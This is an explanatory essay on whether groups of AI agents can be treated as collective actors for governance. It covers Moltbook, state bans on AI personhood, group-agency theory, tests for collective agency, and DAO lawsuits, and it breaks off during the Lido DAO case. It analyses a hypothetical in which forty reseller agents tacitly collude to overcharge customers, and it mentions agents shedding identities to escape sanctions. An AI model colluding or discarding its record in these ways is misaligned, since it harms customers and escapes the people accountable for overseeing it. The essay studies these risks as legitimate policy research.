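# Governing groups of AI agents as collective actors without legal personhood

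## Background: groups of AI agents and the law of persons

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools in pursuit of a goal, without a human approving each step. One agent may book travel for its owner, while another buys computing time. Several agents that interact and adapt to one another form a multi-agent system. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) noted in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that groups of agents were already trading million-dollar assets. They expected such groups to spread into energy, transport and personal errands.

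Courts have long treated groups of people as single actors. A company can sign a lease, own property and lose a lawsuit, even as its staff and shareholders change. Groups of AI agents can also act together, and their joint conduct can cost other people money. But nobody can sue such a group in its own name, because neither the group nor any agent in it is a legal person. Anyone who wants to govern the group has to decide whether to treat it as a collective actor, meaning a single actor for the purposes of explanation or governance. They then need an institution, a human or a company through which to apply rules.

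### Settings where agents deal only with agents

A machine-only ecosystem is a setting in which only AI agents act and interact. Humans may own or host the agents, or bear the consequences, but they take no part in the interactions.

The best-known candidate is Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that opened in late January 2026, where agents post, comment and vote while their human creators watch. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported that Meta agreed to buy the site on March 10. According to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), a person creates an account by directing an agent to a file of instructions. The agent then registers and receives an access key and a link, which the person can use to claim the account by confirming an email address and publishing a code on X. The site's documentation recommends that agents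 return every 30 minutes to read, reply and vote, so an account can stay active without a human commanding each action. On October 1, 2026, the site listed 2.92 million registered agents, of which 214,000 (7.3%) had a verified link to a human.

*Machine-only* fits Moltbook's design better than its practice. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as a society with no human users in the loop. But the security company Wiz reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that the site's database, which it had found open to anyone on the internet, showed about 17,000 humans behind 1.5 million agents, or some 88 agents each. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) adds that any human with an access key could post in the name of any registered agent. The exchanges remain between machines when owners only run agents and set their goals, but a human who writes a post and sends it under an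 agent's name has joined the exchange. Readers cannot tell the two cases apart from the posts on the site.

The activity nonetheless follows patterns that no single participant chose. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active accounts. It found many of the regularities of human forums, including that a few accounts produce much of the activity and that attention to a post fades in a similar way over time. However, upvotes scaled with the size of a discussion differently than they do on human forums. Humans may have written some of the posts, and a statistical pattern is weaker evidence of collective agency than a shared goal. Under tests of collective agency, a group qualifies when the best explanation of its joint behaviour is that it is one agent with its own goals.

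There is less evidence that agents pay one another. Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, date the first signs to late 2024, when agents began to carry out blockchain transactions through Virtuals Protocol without continuous human intervention. In 2025, Google released its Agent-to-Agent protocol, a common standard that lets agents coordinate directly. The technical means for a market of agents therefore exist, whatever its present size.

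Three kinds of people or companies are involved in any such setting. The developer built the model the agent runs on, the owner is the person or company the agent runs for, and the operator runs the marketplace or forum where agents meet. On Moltbook, the operator is now Meta, and the owner is whoever set the agent up. Any of the three may be the responsible person, meaning the human or company that the law can find, question and hold liable for what an agent or group does. Finding the owner of any of the 2.7 million Moltbook accounts without a verified link would take an investigation.

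### What legal personhood consists of

Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold legal rights and duties in one's own name. It implies nothing about consciousness or moral worth, and lawyers usually break it down into separate capacities. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a proposal for companies built around AI systems, sets the minimum for such a company as the power to hold property in its own name, make enforceable contracts, sue and be sued. The remaining capacity is to bear duties, such as paying tax or keeping a product safe.

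The capacity to own property gives a person assets that can be used to satisfy a court order to pay. The capacity to contract lets a person make promises that the other side can enforce. The power to sue lets a person collect an unpaid bill without a patron's help, and exposure to suit gives injured people a defendant. An AI agent may hold the password to a bank account and agree to terms with a supplier, but in law the money and the promises belong, if they belong to anyone, to a human or company behind it.

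Legislators and courts have sometimes granted some of the capacities without the others. Corporations own and contract but do not vote. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes how, under maritime law, the authorities can arrest a ship and a claimant can sue the ship itself. It also notes that the Whanganui River in New Zealand has been a legal person since 2017. Duties have been an obstacle to recognition as a person. In the 2010s lawyers asked New York courts to recognize two captive chimpanzees as legal persons and free them. An appellate court refused because the animals' abilities did not amount to a capacity to bear legal duties, as Ehrett (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*.

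Most legal systems recognise only two kinds of person, according to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026): natural persons, who are human beings, and juridical persons, such as companies, to which the law grants certain rights and duties. Nearly all juridical persons are groups of humans, so a regulator can influence a company by fining it, because its directors want to avoid fines. A group made up only of AI agents has no human members to influence in this way.

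No jurisdiction grants legal personhood to AI systems. In a 2017 resolution, the European Parliament raised the possibility of making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The idea met a backlash from technologists and, Ehrett notes, has not reappeared in later resolutions.

### State laws that rule it out

In the United States, by contrast, state legislators have moved to rule out AI personhood. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counted bills in twelve states since 2022 that would deny AI systems legal status, declare that they are not conscious, or both. By September 2026, four states had banned AI personhood.

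Idaho was the first state to act, in 2022, when it denied personhood to artificial intelligence, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. The same section of the Idaho Code, *Personhood Status* (2023), protects the standing of corporations and other business entities. North Dakota's ban became law in April 2023, as Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) reported. The Utah Legislature (2024) barred government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, and defined the term as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or of any other person. Tennessee followed on April 28, 2026. According to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, the state's code now excludes AI, algorithms, software and any type of machine from its definition of "person".

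Two much-discussed bills have not become law. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed House Bill 3546 by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the bill stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order for states* (2026). Ohio's House Bill 469 had three committee hearings in October and November 2025, and the Ohio House's page for *House Bill 469* lists none since.

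The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is the most detailed of these texts. Under it, an AI system could not own property, serve as a company officer or manager, or bear liability. Its assets would belong to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The owner or user who directed or employed the system would be liable for harm it caused, and developers would be liable where a defect in design, construction or instructions caused the harm.

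Sponsors of these bills argue mainly from accountability, though some add religious reasons. According to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, the Oklahoma sponsor, Cody Maynard, told reporters that a company whose self-driving car crashes must not be able to blame the software. Critics share the concern about accountability but doubt the remedy. Commentators in AI Frontiers think the bans change little today, since AI systems had no legal rights to lose, and mainly serve to stop judges from recognising AI personhood later. Tony Rost, in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), objects that none of the laws has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review.

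The two sides disagree most about cases in which no human or company is plainly at fault. A ban keeps pressure on identifiable companies but does nothing about an agent whose owner nobody can find. The critics see a limited legal status as a possible way to reach such an agent. Ohio's bill also shows how much the debate has focused on single machines. It defines "emergent properties" as unanticipated behaviours arising from the internal algorithms of *an* AI system, but never uses the term again. It has no rule for harm that arises between systems with different owners.

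### Why a group is harder to govern than one agent

When one agent has one owner, a court applying existing law can start by asking whether the owner took reasonable care, because the owner chose the agent, set its goal and can switch it off. When agents act as a group, it is harder to establish who chose them, who set the goal and who can switch them off.

Authority over a group of agents is divided among owners, developers and the operator. Each owner controls a few agents, each developer has shaped the habits of many agents but directs none, and the operator sets the rules of the venue but gives no agent its goal. Even an owner who behaves perfectly can correct only their own agents' share of the group's conduct. Making each agent faithful to its owner does not solve the problem either, because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, agents that serve their owners well can still come into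 conflict when the owners' interests diverge.

Membership is also unstable, because agents are software. Human groups change members too, but people cannot be copied or merged. An owner can copy an agent nine times and shut down the original, leaving nine agents with its skills but not its record. Agents can also merge, pooling their memory and funds. Chaffer and colleagues warn of "identity shedding", in which an agent keeps its learned abilities and capital but discards an earlier version's reputation, liabilities or sanctions (penalties for breaking a rule, such as fines, suspensions or lost deposits). They compare the result to a shell company, which leaves a successful claimant with nobody to collect from.

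A group of agents can also cause harm that no member intended. Much of the law on wrongdoing depends on what somebody knew, meant or carelessly overlooked. Hammond and colleagues describe groups of agents that combine or collude to develop goals or capabilities which nobody can attribute to any individual agent. An inspector who examined each agent separately could find every one acting within its instructions and still miss the problem, because the harm comes from how the agents respond to one another.

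### Forty agents on a marketplace

In a hypothetical case that combines these difficulties, forty AI agents each buy processor time and resell it through an operator's online marketplace. Thirty-two of the agents belong to five known firms, and the other eight have no traceable owner. All forty run on models from three developers, so at least two of the five firms must depend on the same developer.

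The agents divide the market without exchanging messages about prices. Each sells to its own customers and leaves the others' customers alone. They can do this without a plan, because an agent that has lost money whenever it undercut a rival can learn to stop undercutting. If all forty learn this, the result resembles what a cartel would have agreed on. Hammond and colleagues call such conduct collusion, by which they mean cooperation among agents in a setting, such as a market, where people want them to compete.

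The customers are outside the group and place their orders through their own software. Together they pay $10,000 more per round than they would have if the agents had competed, an overcharge of $3 million over 300 rounds. Every agent sells the same amount, so each agent's sales account for $250 of the overcharge per round and $75,000 over the whole period. The 32 agents with known owners account for $2.4 million, and the eight without for $600,000.

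A customer who discovers the overcharge can look up five firms, three developers and one operator. But the message logs contain no agreement on prices to show a court, and eight of the sellers have nobody behind them to sue.

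## When a group of AI agents counts as one actor

Coordination, collective agency and responsibility are easy to confuse, but each requires its own evidence and justifies a different kind of intervention. Agents coordinate when their actions fit one another, as when drivers all keep to the right. A group has collective agency when it is best explained as one agent. It bears responsibility when it also makes sense to blame it for what it did. Evidence that forty sellers coordinate is therefore not enough to show that they act as a single seller, or that the group can deserve a penalty.

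### Conditions for a group agent

The usual starting point is *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, which dealt with organised collectives such as firms and states. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) applies the theory to machines. On his account, any agent needs representations of how things are, goals for how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals and in line with those representations. Someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to fetch it meets all three conditions. A company can meet them too, since its accounts record how things stand, its board adopts targets, and its staff act on both.

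List thinks that such agency is real, not just a figure of speech. Economists explain what firms do by treating each one as a single profit-maximiser, and scholars of international relations model states as strategic players. He argues that if nobody can make sense of a collective's behaviour without ascribing agency to it, that is a provisional reason to believe the agency exists, just as physicists have reason to believe in gravity because they cannot do without it. The argument covers only groups that need this kind of explanation, which excludes pedestrians who happen to share a street. It also excludes workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good, although they act together and gain by it. In those cases List locates the agency in the individuals.

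A firm differs from a group of villagers mainly in how it is organised. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes the philosopher Peter French's view that a corporation's organisational chart and decision rules turn the acts of individuals into a decision of the company. A company can still be an agent when its members disagree about its direction, as long as treating it as one agent explains what it does.

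List adds three conditions that an agent must meet to be responsible: it must be able to judge its choices as right or wrong and respond to that judgement, have the information it needs to judge them, and control which option it takes. Animals pursue goals but don't meet the first condition. Many companies can meet all three, because they have compliance departments and ethics committees through which they can consider an objection, change course and give reasons to outsiders.

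List's example of what goes wrong without corporate responsibility is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987 with the loss of almost two hundred lives. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the harm. He thinks treating the company itself as responsible might have closed this gap. He also warns against concluding that something is responsible merely because no human is, since a hurricane, for example, is not responsible for the damage it causes.

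### When the group's view is not its members' view

Suppose three AI agents buy supplies from a shared budget. Their instructions allow a purchase only if the supplier is certified and the price is under a cap. The agents have read different documents and vote as follows.

| | Is the supplier certified? | Is the price under the cap? | Should we buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
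| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | No (2 to 1) |

Each of the three agents is consistent, but a majority finds that the supplier meets each requirement, and a majority still rejects the purchase that follows. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The agents can escape it only by overruling a majority on something. If they vote on the requirements and let the results decide the purchase, they buy even though two of the three oppose it. If they vote directly on the purchase, they refuse it and have no reason to give the supplier, because they have recorded that it met both requirements.

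With a third requirement, such as a delivery date, the group can even make a purchase that all three agents oppose. If each agent rejects a different requirement and accepts the other two, every requirement passes by two votes to one, and a group that follows those votes will make the purchase.

List draws on formal results showing that a group that wants consistent views cannot in general settle each issue by counting its members' views on that issue alone. The group's view on one issue may depend on everything its members think about related issues, and in extreme cases no member shares that view. He concludes that it may not always be plausible to blame the members for what the group then does.

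An auditor who read the three agents' logs would find three refusals and a completed order. The voting rule explains this result, so the auditor should next ask who chose it. List accepts that humans can answer for a group's actions if they carried them out, authorised them or designed the organisation, and the person who wrote the voting rule counts as a designer.

### Predicting the group as one agent

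Many groups of AI agents have no voting rule, and an outsider sees only what they do. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond therefore start from behaviour in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026). They count a group as a collective agent when a simpler model, with one rational agent in place of the members, still predicts what the group does, both before and after someone changes the circumstances.

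The detailed model is a causal game, a diagram of what influences what. It contains the agents' decisions, chance events and the outcomes the agents care about. Each of these variables has a mechanism, the rule that produces its value. The mechanism for a decision is the agent's policy, which is what the agent would do in each situation it might face. An investigator can change one mechanism, such as what a sale pays, and work out how the agents' policies adjust.

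The investigator uses a rationality relation to decide whether a policy is rational. For every possible setting of the other mechanisms, the relation lists the policies that a rational agent with a given goal could adopt. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use best response, which lists only the policies with the highest expected value for that goal. A decision-maker counts as an agent with that goal if its actual policy is on the list in every setting.

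The remaining step is abstraction. The investigator merges the detailed variables into fewer high-level ones, such as forty sales figures into one total, and specifies how each low-level value and change translates into high-level terms. The investigator can then predict the effect of a change either by making it among the members, letting them respond and summarising the result, or by translating the change first and letting the single high-level agent respond. If both methods give the same probabilities of outcomes for every change under study, the simple model is a valid abstraction. If its single agent is also rational with respect to some goal, the group counts as a collective agent with that goal.

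Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, where software learns from rewards. These systems have two parts, and neither pursues the reward itself. The critic tries to accurately predict the reward that each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward.

Suppose action 1 leads to a good state with probability 0.2 and action 2 with probability 0.7. The good state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the bad state with probability 0.1. An accurate critic predicts 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for action 1 and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for action 2, so the actor takes action 2, which has the higher prediction. Swapping the two states' reward probabilities changes the predictions to 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 1. A single agent that maximised reward would make the same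 choices, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for any probabilities. The actor and critic together therefore have an incentive to influence the state of the world, although a standard analysis of either one alone finds no such incentive.

They also measured how closely countries resemble single agents under different voting rules. In their simulation, 1,000 citizens in five countries vote on how much their own country will pollute, and each citizen gains from local pollution but suffers from the world total. They shifted the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and computed the new outcome. They trained a neural network to translate each shift into a change in five national goals, used those goals to predict pollution in 500 new cases, and compared the predictions with a forecast that ignored the shift.

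| Voting rule | How each country decides | Error with countries as single agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Payments reward honest reports of preferences, and the level with the greatest total benefit wins | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | The middle vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | One citizen, drawn by lot, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

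The result for the first rule is mainly a check on the method, because a country under that rule is mathematically guaranteed to behave exactly like one agent. Median voting has no such guarantee, so its 88.6% is more informative. Under the random dictator, a country's decisions follow a different citizen's preferences at each draw, and the single-agent model did worse than the forecast that ignored the shift. The test can therefore give a negative result, which matters because critics suspect it of finding agents everywhere. The simulation is deliberately simple and contains no language models.

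A shared goal does not by itself make a group of AI agents a collective agent. For example, two agents might each receive 1 point if both go left, 2 points if both go right and nothing if they split up. If both are going left, neither gains by switching alone, so they can keep going left indefinitely, whereas a single agent controlling both would go right. The pair passes the test only if each agent anticipates the other's response when choosing.

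Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group cannot be a collective agent, except in a trivial sense, if no member's policy ever changes in response to changes in the other mechanisms. The proof assumes that the simple model represents separately all the situations that the members can tell apart.

### Measuring what the members reveal only together

That test needs a causal model of the members, which outsiders seldom have. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, works from records of behaviour alone. His measure uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, counted in bits. The main formula is:

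*Synergy = I(group now; group next) − [I(member 1 now; group next) + … + I(member n now; group next)]*

*I* is mutual information. The first term measures how well the group's present state predicts its next state, and the terms in brackets measure how well each member alone predicts that next state. A positive result means the group carries information about its future beyond what its members provide individually.

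Suppose two agents each pick 0 or 1 in every round, and the group's state is whether their picks match. Each agent's picks look random on their own, but whether the two match never changes from one round to the next. The group's state therefore predicts its next state perfectly, which gives 1 bit, while neither agent's pick predicts anything, so synergy is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If the agents instead always make the same pick and repeat it every round, and that pick is the group's state, either agent alone predicts the next state perfectly, so synergy is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Agents that duplicate one another therefore lower synergy, however closely they coordinate.

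Riedl applied the formula to a guessing game. Ten agents running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, each name a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot see one another's guesses and do not know how many are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so a group does better when some members adjust their guesses and others keep theirs.

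He ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character with a job and a personality. The third prompt included the persona and also told each agent to think about what the others might guess and to complement it.

| Prompt | Groups with significant synergy between pairs of agents | Information that three agents jointly hold about the group's next error |
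|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37% | About zero |
| Persona | 44% | About zero |
| Persona and thinking about others | 18% | Clearly above zero |

Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts. On the main formula, about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold, which is no more than chance would produce. The evidence for synergy comes from the pooled groups, whose typical score was above zero under all three prompts. The measure can therefore show that groups of a certain kind tend to have synergy, but it is weak evidence about any one group.

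The plain groups also had plenty of synergy, though their joint behaviour stayed erratic and showed little sign of common purpose. Only the agents told to think about one another settled into a stable pattern, with distinct roles and joint behaviour that an observer could predict. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information that several agents share) predicted success on its own, but the two together did, which Riedl takes to mean that a group needs both different roles and a common aim. He cautions that synergy is a structural property and not a sign of sophisticated thought.

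GPT-4.1 is now old, and the other models on which Riedl repeated the experiment (Llama 3.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3) are not meaningfully newer. All three showed signs of synergy, though the evidence for the smallest version of Llama was weak. Qwen3's agents also tended to loop endlessly over what the other players might be doing, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it. Riedl and Rosas (2026) defended the measure a year later in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, but still relied on the earlier experiments.

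*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared human and AI groups at the same kind of game. When told the size of the error, human groups corrected about 77% of it in the next round and gradually approached the target, while AI groups corrected about 139% on average and overshot. In the largest human groups, 19% of players kept one number for a whole game, which made the task easier for everyone else. No AI player did this. The models tested, DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, were not new.

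Tests on newer models measure coordination rather than synergy, and their results vary widely. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), the best team, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 18.1% on the easy version of a task in which teammates can trade with and revive one another. But on the hard version, its coordination score matched that of agents trained for a billion steps.

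*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes tests of agents that shared a memory store and were not told to coordinate. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra coordinated in all 50 runs, those on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 2 of 50, and those on Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash in none of 100. The difference was mostly in whether the agents wrote to the store, since models that seldom coordinated could still read it. So whether a group coordinates may depend on which model its members run on and what facilities the operator provides.

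None of these experiments shows a group with goals of its own. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. The evidence since then concerns coordination, but risk planners already consider the possibility of collective agency. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines emergent collective agency as a population of agents showing capabilities *or* goals that no single agent has. A group can have one without the other. For example, the "patchwork" hypothesis is that general intelligence might first arise in a network of narrower agents. This is a claim about joint capability, and such a network could be very capable without having goals as a group.

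### Three objections

Almost anything looks like an agent if the observer may choose its goal after seeing what it does. A stone, for example, behaves exactly as something that wanted to lie still would. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge this mathematically. If a goal gives every outcome the same value, every policy is a best response to it, so everything is an agent. They therefore require a non-trivial agent's policy to differ between at least two settings of the other mechanisms, which excludes the stone and a thermostat whose rule never changes.

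Many goals can fit the same behaviour, so an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone which goal is the right one. The observer can guard against this by naming the goal in advance, predicting the effect of a change that nobody has yet made, and comparing that prediction with a simpler model's. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge a similar difficulty in their theory, which does not fix what counts as a part, which group quantity to predict or over what interval. They ask researchers to justify those choices and to vary them.

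Others correctly object that successful prediction does not establish responsibility, and List agrees. People can predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win, but they don't hold it responsible for those moves. Fourie reports a stronger version of the objection from the philosopher Manuel Velasquez, who held that only conscious individuals have intentions in the full sense. In his view, a group has only "as if" intentions, either by analogy or because someone decides to treat it as having them.

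List answers part of this objection. He treats successful prediction as evidence of agency, not as its definition, and he requires the three further conditions to be met before anyone assigns blame. Where Velasquez is right, this matters less for regulation than it seems. Fourie separates legal agency, which concerns outward acts and their legal effects, from moral agency, which concerns inner motives. On this distinction, a legislature can fine a company without deciding whether the company has inner motives.

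Markets are the hardest case because they coordinate people well, yet few would call them agents. When frost kills part of the coffee harvest, the price rises, drinkers cut back and growers elsewhere plant more, as if someone had planned it. Jørgensen and colleagues include a market of buyers and sellers in their introductory examples of groups that people might see as one agent. Judging by his example of the villagers, List would probably disagree.

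Under textbook conditions, a competitive market trades the quantity that maximises the combined gains of buyers and sellers. A model with a single planner therefore predicts that quantity correctly, and the market could pass the behavioural test. But a supply-and-demand model predicts the same quantity without a planner, so nobody needs to ascribe agency to the market, and List's argument for the reality of group agency does not apply to it. Which standard to use depends on the purpose. A forecaster may use the single-agent model wherever it predicts well, but a regulator who wants to give an order needs an organisation that can receive it and act on it.

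### Verdicts on the forty sellers

The forty agents that resell processor time would probably fail List's conditions. Each agent tracks prices and seeks sales, but the group keeps no common record, has no rule for settling disagreements and has never adopted a target. These sellers, who leave one another's customers alone, resemble the villagers more than a firm.

After a finding of mere coordination, the operator could still change whatever makes undercutting unprofitable, and the authorities could investigate the five known firms one at a time. But the finding would not justify a penalty on the group itself, because there would be nothing to penalise apart from its members.

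The behavioural test could overturn that finding, since a group may act as one without any visible organisation. An investigator would compare a model in which forty separate agents guard their customers because undercutting has cost them money with one in which a single seller runs all forty to maximise total profit. Both models fit the overcharge of $10,000 per round, so the investigator cannot tell from the existing records which is right. To test them, the operator could raise the cost of processor time for ten of the agents. A single seller would move those agents' customers to the other thirty, if they had spare capacity, because total profit would rise. Separate agents would keep their customers and either accept lower profits or raise their prices.

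If the customers moved, and kept moving as the investigator varied the costs, that would support the single-seller model. If each of the forty policies stayed fixed whatever happened to the others, the proof by Jørgensen and colleagues would rule out collective agency. This could happen if, for example, the agents had stopped learning and were repeating old behavior.

A finding of collective agency would justify treating the forty agents as a unit for prediction and control, but it would not justify blame. Inspecting or replacing agents one by one would be a poor remedy, since the others could take over the customers of any agent that left. The operator would have grounds to test or suspend the whole group, including the eight agents with no traceable owner, without proof that any member intended the overcharge.

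Riedl's formula suits this case badly. If the division of customers is perfectly stable, nothing varies from round to round and the score is zero. If all forty prices rise and fall together, so that each price alone gives the same 1 bit of information about the next round, the score is 1 − 40 = −39, far below that of forty unrelated agents. A positive score would not show that a group is one actor either, because Riedl's plain groups had positive scores on average without any stable common course. At most, a score could justify closer monitoring.

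The clearest verdict is that the group itself cannot bear responsibility. Some of the forty agents may be able to discuss competition law fluently when asked, but the group has no way to consider a rule against dividing customers, decide to obey it and explain itself. It therefore fails List's first condition for responsibility, whatever the behavioural test finds. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or at least its legal representatives, can bear responsibility. For the forty agents, that means turning to the people who ran them, authorised them or designed the system. Whether a court could hear a claim against the group itself is a separate question that depends on legal tests, such as whether people joined by consent for a common purpose.

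These verdicts depend on facts that the operator partly controls. If the marketplace gave the agents a shared memory, a vote on prices and a pooled fund, the group would have a record, a way to adopt goals and a way to act on them, and would come much closer to meeting List's conditions for agency. If the group also had a procedure for hearing complaints and changing its behavior in response, it would begin to meet his conditions for responsibility.

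## How law deals with groups that are not legal persons

A court can hear a claim about a group without deciding whether the group has goals of its own. People often go into business, run clubs or commit crimes together without forming a company, and legislators and judges have several ways of dealing with such groups. To use one of these, a claimant must show that the group meets the legal test, find a way to bring it to court, and work out whose money will pay if the claim succeeds.

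The closest precedents for groups of AI agents are cases about decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). Members of a DAO vote with digital tokens, and programs on a blockchain carry out much of what they decide. Many DAOs never register a company, and their members may know one another only by account number. Defendants have argued in court that a DAO is only software.

### Accidental partners: bZx DAO

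Under California law, two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, whether or not they intend to. Each partner is personally liable for all of the partnership's debts. The rule helps claimants, who don't need registration papers to show that a partnership exists, but people can become partners without realising it.

In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, users of a cryptocurrency lending and trading service tried to recover stolen money from the people who governed the service. The founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, had run it through a company, bZeroX LLC. In August 2021 they handed control to the bZx DAO, made up of holders of the service's governance tokens, and the company dissolved. That November, a hacker sent one of the developers a phishing email and then stole about $55 million of users' cryptocurrency. The DAO approved a compensation plan, but the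 claimants found it unsatisfactory and sued the founders and several investors for negligence, arguing that they were liable as partners in the DAO.

According to the law firm Proskauer, the judge looked for allegations that the alleged partners could take part in management, shared profits and losses, and contributed money, property or services. Token holders could propose and vote on changes, spend the treasury, and vote to pay it out to themselves. In March 2023 the judge let the partnership claim go ahead. He was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which assumes the claimant's facts are true, so the decision did not establish that anybody owed money.

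Membership of the alleged partnership depended on holding tokens. The judge dropped two companies from the case, including bZeroX, because they held none. He also dismissed the claims against Bean, who allegedly did hold tokens, because the court lacked jurisdiction over him. Some defendants argued that the victims might hold tokens too, which would make them partners and so liable for their own losses. The judge left that question for later.

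### Suing the group in its own name: Ooki DAO

In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets in the United States, sued Ooki DAO, formerly the bZx DAO, for running an unregistered trading platform. It also announced a $250,000 settlement with bZeroX and its founders. The CFTC sued the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group of people who join together by consent for a common purpose without forming a company, although it could have sued the token holders individually.

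Nobody appeared in court for the DAO when the CFTC sued it. Four outside organisations, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, filed briefs arguing that a DAO is a technology and that suing it was like suing the internet. Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in his *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). The founders had controlled the platform with administrative keys, then passed the keys to the token holders. Orrick reasoned that since the CFTC could have sued the founders' company for how it used the keys, it could sue the DAO on the same basis.

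California defines an unincorporated association as two or more persons joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. Orrick found that the DAO included two or more persons because it consisted of token holders, and no objector had argued that token holders were not persons. He found mutual consent because anyone who did not want a say in running the DAO could have sold or given away their tokens. Members who voted against a proposal, or did not vote, had still consented to govern the DAO together.

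The common purpose was to govern the DAO and its treasury. The objectors cited rulings that street gangs are not unincorporated associations because their purpose is unlawful. Orrick replied that a trading platform is lawful if its operators follow the regulations. California courts also require that the group act under a common name and that fairness call for recognising it. He thought the fairness requirement was easy to meet, since the platform was allegedly breaking federal law and someone had to be responsible.

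The CFTC also had to deliver the lawsuit to a defendant that had no address and no officers. Federal rules let a claimant follow state law, and California law normally requires delivery to an officer or another authorised person. If a group has no such person, a court can order delivery to a member plus a letter to the group's last known address. Ooki DAO had never had an address, so Orrick used a general provision that lets a court approve any method reasonably calculated to give actual notice.

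The CFTC had sent the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted them in its discussion forum. Soon afterwards, somebody posted in the forum to acknowledge the lawsuit and discuss what to do next, which persuaded Orrick that the DAO knew about it. Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC's Service of Process Through Online Forum, Chat Box* (2022) explains that the CFTC needed to notify only some of the token holders, because it was suing the DAO rather than each of them. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order to Serve Individuals or Show Cause* (2022), Orrick still told the CFTC to serve Bean and Kistner as well, as a precaution, after it mentioned at a hearing that both men held tokens.

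The DAO never responded, and Orrick ruled against it by default in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023). The Commodity Exchange Act applies to any "person", which it defines to include associations, so the DAO was a person for the purposes of this statute even though nobody had incorporated it. Orrick fined it $214,514 for each of three violations, $643,542 in total, and permanently banned it from repeating them. He also ordered the removal of its website, since this might be the only way to make the ban effective. According to the CFTC (2023), that part of the order also binds the companies that host the site or register its domain name.

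The penalty is a debt of the DAO, so the obvious source of payment is the treasury that its token holders control. However, the CFTC had separately found the founders liable, as members, for debts arising from the DAO's violations. Matsumura and Hopkins, in *The Legal Landscape for DAOs*, note that nobody has a legal incentive to defend a DAO if doing so may make them personally liable. A regulator can therefore win by default without anyone who has a stake in the outcome contesting its arguments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Court Rules Digital Asset DAOs Can Be Sued by the CFTC* (2023) stresses that the ruling on delivery was preliminary and that the DAO could still appear and dispute it, but the DAO never appeared.

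### Active and passive investors: Lido DAO

Lido DAO pools its users' cryptocurrency and uses it as the deposit that the Ethereum blockchain requires from those who verify transactions. It keeps 5% of the rewards, or roughly $50 million a year. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of its tokens on an exchange in 2023 and sold them at a loss. He sued because Lido had not registered the tokens as securities.

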